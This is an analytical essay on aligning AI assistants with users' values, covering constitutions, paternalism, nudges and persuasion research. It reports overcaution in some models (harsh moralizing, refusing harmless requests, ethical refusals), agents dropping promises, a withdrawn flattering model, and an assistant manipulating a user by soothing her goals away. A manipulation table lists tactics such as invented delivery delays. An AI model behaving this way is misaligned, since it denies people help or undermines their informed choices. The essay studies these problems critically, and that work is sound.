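Anthropic introduced this kind of training in December 2022, in a paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues called *Constitutional AI*. The researchers started with a chatbot they had trained only to be helpful and sent it requests meant to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. After it replied, for instance by recommending an app, they showed it a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and asked it to criticize and rewrite its reply. They repeated this several times with different principles, then trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

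The new model then wrote pairs of replies to such requests, and an AI judge estimated which reply in each pair better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The judge's probabilities, such as 0.8 for one reply and 0.2 for the other, replaced human judgments of harmlessness in training the reward model, but people still judged helpfulness. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme replies.

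Bai and colleagues wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections, because earlier ones tended to refuse without explanation. The new assistant often did explain, but models trained for too long became harsh, or told most people who sent a harmful request that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic recognized the moralizing problem early, writing in 2023 that the method sometimes produced a judgmental or annoying model and that it had added principles to encourage more proportionate replies.

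### What the current documents ask for

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long essay. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly prefer cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. They suggest that a model required to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

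Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her request, but also to respect her right to decide matters within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix the bug her way. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because he does them good and not out of compulsion. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Askell and colleagues also observe that people generally find paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

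OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about the conflict between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help him think, but it should not treat its prediction of his decision as a decision he has made.

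This gives considered preferences a limited role. If the assistant predicts that the user will regret the email, it has reason to say so, but not to withhold the email. Yudkowsky's AI would have acted on such predictions.

OpenAI also restricts how GPT uses what it remembers about people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that GPT should not mention a fact about the user just because it remembers it, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Preferences GPT infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

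According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since a pause barely inconveniences the user and plenty of people have wished they had taken one.

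### Whose ideals they are

The people who wrote these documents mostly work for the companies, and the documents reflect their outlook. An essay in Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution as aggressively Western because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. A user who thinks her family should have a say in whom she marries may not consider an assistant neutral if it defers to her alone. Anthropic did ask 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026), but that is different from asking which principles AI should follow.

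In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public propose the principles. Their project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The team kept the statements with broad support across the opinion groups that emerged, merged similar ones and trained a small model on the result.

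About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable, helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. Perhaps the public and the company wanted much the same assistant, or perhaps the exact wording of short principles makes little difference to a model. The method also dropped statements that divided people, so it gave the model little guidance on contested questions, where a company's choice of whose ideals to follow matters most.

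In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to questions chosen to be divisive, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what to pay attention to when replying well, which turned slogans such as "pro-life" into descriptions of how to treat the girl. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. These judgments connected the values in a *moral graph*, which ranks a value highly if many participants thought adopting it made people wiser.

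In the study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had given their votes extra weight. The study did not train a model on the graph, so it shows that people liked the procedure but not that they would like the resulting assistant. The outcome also depends on who votes. Huckleberry Finn's neighbors, for example, might have agreed that a boy grows wiser when he learns to respect a slaveholder's property.

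*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the moral graph, which three of the paper's lead contributors designed, as an early example of a "thick model of value". Thick models restrict what can count as a value, to exclude slogans, passing tastes and addictions, without settling which values are right. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences can't do this, because ambition and social pressure can lead to the same choice.

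Edelman and colleagues think plain text fails too. Suppose an assistant is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that he learns, or explain the concepts, and the instruction doesn't specify which. This is a good objection to "The AI should be fun", one of the statements the public contributed in 2023. It is weaker against a document like Anthropic's, which gives reasons and an order of priority, though nobody can prove how a model will interpret those either. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell a person's own preferences from suggestions she has accepted. The same doubt applies to the moral graph, because a chatbot conducted the interviews for it.

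### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes a different target. Smart and colleagues summarize the view it criticizes as three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI with data about preferences makes it safe.

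Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people form preferences out of their values and reasons, so a ranking of options leaves out most of what explains it. People may hold values they can't put on a single scale, such as loyalty to a friend and duty to an employer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on despite their different values. A librarian's role, for example, is to find the book a reader asks for, whatever she thinks of his taste. A doctor's role includes asking a patient with a cough whether he smokes, even if he came only for a prescription.

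Defenders of preferences can answer that the word "preference" covers more than their critics allow. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it for everything a person might care about, however far in the future, including fairness and other people. Edelman and colleagues find mathematical representations of such concerns unnatural, but accept that economists can construct them. Somebody also has to choose the norms. If the people affected negotiate them, each will presumably argue for the norms she prefers, so the choice will still depend on preferences. Existing roles can also be unjust, as in Huck's society, which expected a boy who met a runaway slave to turn him in.

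The two sides may disagree less than they seem. Voters' preferences help determine the speed limit, but a taxi driver should obey the limit without asking each passenger how fast she would like to go. Similarly, people's preferences could help determine an assistant's role, while the role determines what the assistant does in a particular conversation. This does not answer the defenders' objection about unjust roles, which is a good reason to keep the norms open to revision.

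### Correcting a mistake and overriding a choice

Political philosophers have long asked how far a helper's role extends to a person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is only possible, Mill thinks people should warn him and, once he knows the risk, let him cross.

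Joel Feinberg developed this distinction in the 1970s and 1980s. *Soft paternalism* protects a person from choices that are not really his own because he is misinformed, confused or under pressure. It also allows brief interference to find out whether a choice is his own. *Hard paternalism* overrides his voluntary, informed choices. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

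Gerald Dworkin distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with his ends. If someone cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with a seat belt, making him wear one serves his own ends. If he cares more about convenience, making him wear one replaces his ends with somebody else's. This distinction seems to favor an assistant that reminds people of their ideals, since the assistant appeals only to ends they have declared. But the assistant has to know how much an ideal matters to someone compared with everything else he wants, and people seldom say that when they declare an ideal.

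Moralizing is not necessarily paternalistic, because a lecture leaves listeners free to do as they like. Mill favored giving people more unwelcome advice than good manners allowed. But he was talking about equals who could answer back, and he feared the pressure of prevailing opinion as much as he feared the law. A remark that is harmless from a friend may not be harmless when one company's assistant makes it to hundreds of millions of people.

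### A cheap flight for an environmentalist

Suppose a user once told his assistant that he is a committed environmentalist and now asks it to book the cheapest flight to Rome. The assistant finds these options (the figures are hypothetical).

| Option | Price | Travel time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight with one stop | $90 | 6 hours | 260 kg |
| Direct flight | $105 | 2 hours | 170 kg |
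| Night train | $140 | 13 hours | 20 kg |

It could book the $90 flight without comment. That is what he asked for, and he may have good reasons, such as an overdrawn account or a sick mother in Rome. Like the father who drives to school but wants fewer cars there, he may also support a tax on all flights without feeling bound to give up his own. But if he had searched himself, he would probably have seen the direct flight. An agent that returns only what he literally asked for keeps him from learning something he might have wanted to know.

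The assistant could instead tell him once that a direct flight costs $15 more and emits about a third less, and book whichever he picks. Much like Mill's warning at the bridge, this gives him a fact he may not have and doesn't presume that it should change his mind. The wording matters more than the length. "As an environmentalist, do you really need this trip?" is also a single remark, but it gives him no new information and implies that he hasn't thought about his own principles.

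Repeating the reminder is much harder to defend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he would switch after hearing about the direct flight, that switching would be worth $20 to him, and that reading the reminder costs him 50 cents in time and irritation. The first reminder is then worth 0.10 × $20 − $0.50 = $1.50 to him on average. Once he has heard it and declined, the chance that he will switch may be only 1%, and a second reminder is worth 0.01 × $20 − $0.50, a loss of 30 cents. Counting the benefit to the climate might justify more reminders, but then the assistant should remind everyone who flies, not just people who have said they care about the climate.

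If the assistant refuses to book the flight, it overrides the user's informed choice. Protecting his integrity is a weak justification, because the assistant can't know from one remark that his environmentalism matters more to him than his reason for going to Rome. If it refuses for the sake of the climate, its reason is harm to others, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. But refusing him while booking the same seat for a passenger who had never mentioned the environment would be odd, and users would soon learn not to mention their ideals.

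Both companies' documents seem to rule out the refusal. Askell and colleagues' example of the bug suggests that the assistant should voice a concern once and then do as the user wishes. Under OpenAI's rules, a wish for a low-carbon flight that GPT has inferred from an earlier remark can't override an explicit request for the cheapest one. Neither document clearly settles whether the assistant should mention the direct flight. OpenAI leaves GPT to weigh the usefulness of such context against the risk that it is out of date or that GPT has misread it.

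### How people react to refusals and lectures

Needless refusals of ordinary requests have become rare in companies' own tests. According to Anthropic's 2025 reports, its new Claude models refused well below 1% of harmless requests. Earlier models were much more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

People dislike refusals on moral grounds more than other refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two replies to the same prompt. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than refusals because the model lacked the ability. People minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request, so explaining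 an objection does not always make people like the reply less.

In a second 2025 paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, judge such replies. They rated ethical refusals much more favorably than human users had, but showed no such difference for technical ones. A company that relies on AI judges in constitutional training may therefore reward its assistant for refusals that people dislike, though newer judges may be less lenient.

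*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), by Mingqian Zheng, Wenjia Hu and colleagues, had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Giving general information without details that someone could misuse reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive barely affected how people felt about the reply. The models studied seldom gave such partial answers on their own, and reward models undervalued them.

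None of these studies isolates the flight case, where the user gets what he asked for along with a remark he didn't ask for. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are often testing the models and don't need the answer. More importantly, users' irritation is a poor guide to whether a remark was justified. A company that removed every sentence its users disliked would end up with a flattering model like the one OpenAI had to withdraw.

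### Whether silence is neutral

One reply to the charge of moralizing is that an assistant that never mentions a user's own standards also takes a side. When it ranks flights by price alone, it helps the user act on his immediate wish and gives his longer-held ideals no chance to influence him. The assistant's designers chose that ranking, just as an employer chooses a pension default.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks silence needs no defense, but it doesn't make silence and lecturing equivalent. The user who asked for the cheapest flight can easily ask about emissions, but he will find it harder to disregard an unwanted judgment once he has read it. The argument works best for facts he doesn't know he is missing, since he can't ask for those.

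The assistant could ask him once whether he wants emissions shown with future flights and then do as he says. Constantin notes that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change, so the user could also raise it himself. But few people change such settings, so most would get whatever the company had chosen. Since 2021, Google's flight search has shown estimated emissions next to prices to everyone, whether or not they have said they care about the environment, and it doesn't lecture people who ignore them. Google still had to decide to show emissions beside the price and not, say, how an airline treats its staff.

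## AI that steers people toward their own stated goals

Some people, unlike the environmentalist who wanted a cheap flight, ask their assistant to hold them to their goals. Suppose that in January a woman tells her assistant to stop her from ordering takeaway, because she spends $300 a month on it and wants to save for an apartment. In March, she tells the assistant to order her a $25 curry.

The assistant could place the order, remind her of what she said in January, make her wait twenty minutes, try to talk her out of it, or refuse. Both of her instructions are stated preferences, so a rule that ranks what people say above what they do doesn't determine which one to follow.

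Today's agents would often settle it by accident. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested what AI agents in group chats do with promises they have made. In 31% to 64% of runs, three of the models dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. One small model carried out its promise in 69% of runs after the person it had promised told it not to. Larger models obeyed a direct cancellation, so a leading assistant would probably order the curry. Obeying is normally right, because anyone who receives a promise can release whoever made it. The woman's request was unusual because she asked the assistant not to let her release it.

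### What the January request permits

Philosophers call such an arrangement a *Ulysses contract*. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs to be let go. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) argues that a person has the authority to make such a contract only if she will still hold the same values later and what she says now expresses them better than what she says then.

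By this test, the January request takes priority if the woman still wants the apartment on Thursday and is merely tired. It no longer counts if she has since inherited money or decided she would rather have free evenings than a bigger deposit. But the assistant has to work out which of these is true. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Their case is fairly easy, because Ulysses predicted exactly what he would say, and everyone knows what the song does and that it will stop once the ship has passed. The assistant knows only that the woman wants a curry, which could be because she has flu or a broken stove.

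Ulysses contracts are also used in psychiatry, for patients whose illness comes in episodes. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) argues that they protect the patient's authenticity rather than her control over herself. Doctors can at least look for symptoms to judge whether a patient is herself, but hunger is no sign that someone isn't.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI advisers in general. An adviser can "drop anchor" at the values a user started with or "chase the horizon" by following whatever she values now. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with her about whether she is lapsing from her earlier values or has reconsidered them. This suits choosing a career better than choosing dinner, and a user who wants a particular meal badly enough will say she has reconsidered even if she is lapsing.

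Experiments show that many people want *commitment devices*, which restrict their own later choices. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 bank customers an account that locked their savings until a date or amount they chose. About 28% opened one, and after a year, average balances among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. People also choose these commitments badly. In a later Philippine experiment by Anett John, customers set their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments, and 55% defaulted and paid the penalty.

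A reminder needs the least permission, and the woman has clearly given it. If the assistant orders the curry without saying anything, it does what she asked it not to do, and she could fairly complain on Friday. A short delay is easy to defend because it barely inconveniences her if she has changed her mind. Refusing is harder to justify based on one sentence from ten weeks earlier.

The assistant could have avoided much of this by asking in January how she wanted to be able to cancel. She might have said that a cancellation should take effect the next morning. If the assistant then refused her on Thursday, it would be following a rule she had chosen, and she would be free by Friday. She could still phone the restaurant, so the refusal would bind her far less than the mast bound Ulysses. If the assistant also controlled her bank card, it would need much clearer instructions, with exceptions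 for illness and broken stoves.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein compares good nudges to a GPS device, which helps people get where they want to go and lets them ignore its directions. The woman seems very well suited to this kind of help, since she stated her goal in January.

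But her judgment depends on when someone asks for it. In January she would say that cooking makes her better off, and on Thursday evening she might say that the curry does. In a 2018 paper on the phrase, Sunstein distinguished nudges that serve a clear existing preference or help with self-control from cases where people would be content with either outcome, or where the nudge itself shapes what they think afterwards. He accepted that the test doesn't give a single answer in the latter cases. The curry looks like a self-control problem, but on Friday the woman might be glad either way, because she had the curry or because she saved the money.

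Sunstein has since proposed AI "choice engines" that would help people choose by making up for missing information and behavioral biases. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that they should correct *internalities*, the costs that people impose on their future selves, while leaving people largely free to choose. *Brave New World?* (2025) adds that the law might authorize or require such engines, and that they might also take account of harm to others. An engine that discouraged the curry because of its plastic packaging would no longer serve the woman's stated goal.

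The designers of a choice engine have to decide which judgment counts, as did the designers of the program that inferred people's tastes from their walks past a donut shop. The engine recommends cooking if it treats the woman's impatience on Thursday as a bias, and the curry if it accepts that impatience as her view of how much next year matters. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that anyone who calls a choice flawed needs some standard of correctness. The woman's January request supplies a standard of her own, which is a good reason to prefer an engine that waits for such requests to one that infers people's goals for them.

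Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit the biases they are supposed to correct. A delivery company's assistant, for instance, might follow her January request only on evenings when the company had no drivers free. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues instead that the greatest danger is the engine working as intended. The essay responds to Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), which argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity. According to the essay, the classical liberal case for free choice is that each person knows best what is good for her, but a good enough engine could identify this more accurately than she can. If so, anyone who wants to leave the decision to her needs another reason, such as the value of running one's own life even somewhat badly.

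An older objection to nudges comes from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. In a 2010 paper that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they argue that nudges are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion, to the extent that they undermine a person's control over her own deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their complaint about policies that take advantage of people's "psychological foibles for their own benefit". The objection applies to moving the curry house to the bottom of the list, where the woman probably won't scroll, but not to a reminder, which gives her something to deliberate about.

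Personalization makes such steering harder to notice. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, contrasts a speed hump, which is the same for every driver, with Google Maps, which recalculates as soon as a driver ignores it. Google Maps, Sunstein's favorite comparison, is Yeung's example of a much more powerful kind of nudge, one that keeps adjusting to each person's responses and to everyone else's. An assistant like this might learn that the woman gives in at 7:40, that a photo of an apartment works better than a number, and that guilt works best on Thursdays, and she probably wouldn't notice this pattern even though she saw every reminder.

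Yeung doubts that consent solves the problem. People rarely read privacy policies, and by one estimate reading them would take 244 hours a year. Even when people agree to the use of their data, they haven't agreed to be deceived. The January request is much better consent than a ticked box, but the woman agreed only to the goal, not the methods. The assistant could tell her what it does, as the cafeteria in Yeung's example does with a sign saying it displays healthy food more prominently to help people choose it. Yeung expects such a sign to make the nudge less effective.

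### When help becomes manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines it as an attempt to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the person making the attempt considers faulty. The two definitions often, but not always, agree on what counts as manipulation.

| What the assistant does on Thursday | Hidden influence? | Induces faulty reasoning? |
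|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of what she said in January | No | No |
| Waits twenty minutes and tells her why | No | No |
| Invents a two-hour delivery time | Yes | Yes |
| Moves the curry house down the list without telling her | Yes | Probably not |
| Tells her openly that one curry will cost her the apartment | No | Yes |

The last row is a problem for the first account because everyone can see what the assistant is doing, but it is still frightening her with something false. The list is a problem for the second account because the woman may form no false belief and skip no step of reasoning, but simply never think of curry. Some restaurant has to come first, so the order alone can't be manipulation. The problem seems to be that she assumes the list is an ordinary one.

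Her consent affects the two accounts differently. If she agreed in January that the assistant could rearrange restaurants, the new order is no longer really hidden from her, even if she has forgotten by Thursday. But the invented delivery time would still give her a false belief, even if she had told the assistant to lie when necessary. Her permission might excuse the lie, but it would be odd to say that it stopped the lie from being manipulative.

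*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that description, the assistant may argue with her, but her ability to reject its reasons depends partly on how well it argues.

### How strongly AI can influence people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had picked the topics and researched them in advance. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a test closer to the woman's situation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI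 by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An assistant that answered the woman's order with 37 claims about salt, rent and compound interest might well persuade her. If people take volume as a sign of a strong case, a flood of claims would lead them to reason badly even if every claim were true, but Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether this explains the AI's advantage.

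Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading limits how much one conversation can change a person's politics, but an assistant that speaks to the woman whenever she is hungry doesn't need its effects to last.

Covert influence looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while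 the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI persuasion, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies.

This is less reassuring in the curry case, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the woman brings up takeaway every time she orders. She also can't easily avoid the conversation if she orders dinner through the assistant.

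Telling people about the influence sometimes protects them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, while a label had little effect. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning did not detectably weaken an AI's ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and most of the AI's effect came from evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could also talk people into such theories, but were much less effective when told to be accurate. An honest assistant with good evidence may therefore lose little by telling the woman that it is trying to change her mind. Even if telling her made it less persuasive, that would not justify hiding its intent.

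Trials of AI coaching suggest that it can help people do what they set out to do, though the evidence is uneven:

- **Health.** Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to an automated coaching app or a program with human coaches. About 32% of each group met the targets for weight, exercise or blood sugar after a year. Nobody went without coaching, so the trial doesn't show how much either kind helped.
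- **Spending.** Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, gave some of about 4,000 Americans a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI about inflation and their finances. The AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economics much as it was.
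- **Study.** Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for math practice. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students later did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did no such harm.

The last trial is the best evidence against simply doing what people ask, because the students got what they asked for and learned less. But none of the three trials tested what an assistant should do when someone sets a goal and later tells it to stop.

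### If the assistant can change what she wants

So far the woman's wishes have changed by themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, examines cases where the assistant can change them. In a similar example, a user called Alice asks an assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that request. An assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

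Suppose that each week the assistant can either support the woman's plan to cook or soothe her worries about money. She rates a week of support 2, since cooking is a bit dull. She rates the first week of soothing −1, because she still wants to save. After that she has stopped worrying and rates each week of soothing and curry 5. Over *n* weeks, the totals are

support: 2*n*

soothing: −1 + 5(*n* − 1) = 5*n* − 6,

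so soothing wins over any period longer than two weeks. The result depends on whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | Four weeks of support | Four weeks of soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in January, throughout | 8 | −4 |
| Hers at the time | 8 | 14 |
| Hers at the end, applied to every week | 8 | 20 |

Relying on the January ratings would protect her from the soothing, but it would also hold her to the plan after she had good reason to drop it. It wouldn't even rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him even after he came to hate that life.

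They compare eight rules in all. The other five also have serious costs.

| Rule | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Serve the wishes she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her improve on them, and may still reward pushing her away from them |
| Serve her wishes at the time, but never alter how they develop | It may leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Consider only the next moment | It can still reward influence, such as clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
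| Serve the one set of wishes that designers think correct | Designers have to choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Act only if no version of her would prefer having no assistant, and pick an option that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is very cautious. If the woman's contented March self found even one reminder slightly worse than having no assistant, the assistant could not remind her. They suggest that if a system has no action that is unambiguously good by this rule, designers should consider whether to build it at all.

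Carroll and colleagues' examples are simple, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Their model also can't directly represent a wish about being influenced, such as the woman's in January, when she asked for help resisting takeaway but never asked to stop minding about the money. They think that including such wishes could help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. An assistant with this information could count soothing her worry about money as a failure even if she ended up happy with it. Her wishes about influence might change too, but people often help friends who change their minds without a theory of which preferences count, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI can make similarly acceptable compromises. If a company trained its assistant on her satisfaction in March, such a compromise would be less likely, because she would probably give the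 soothing a thumbs-up.
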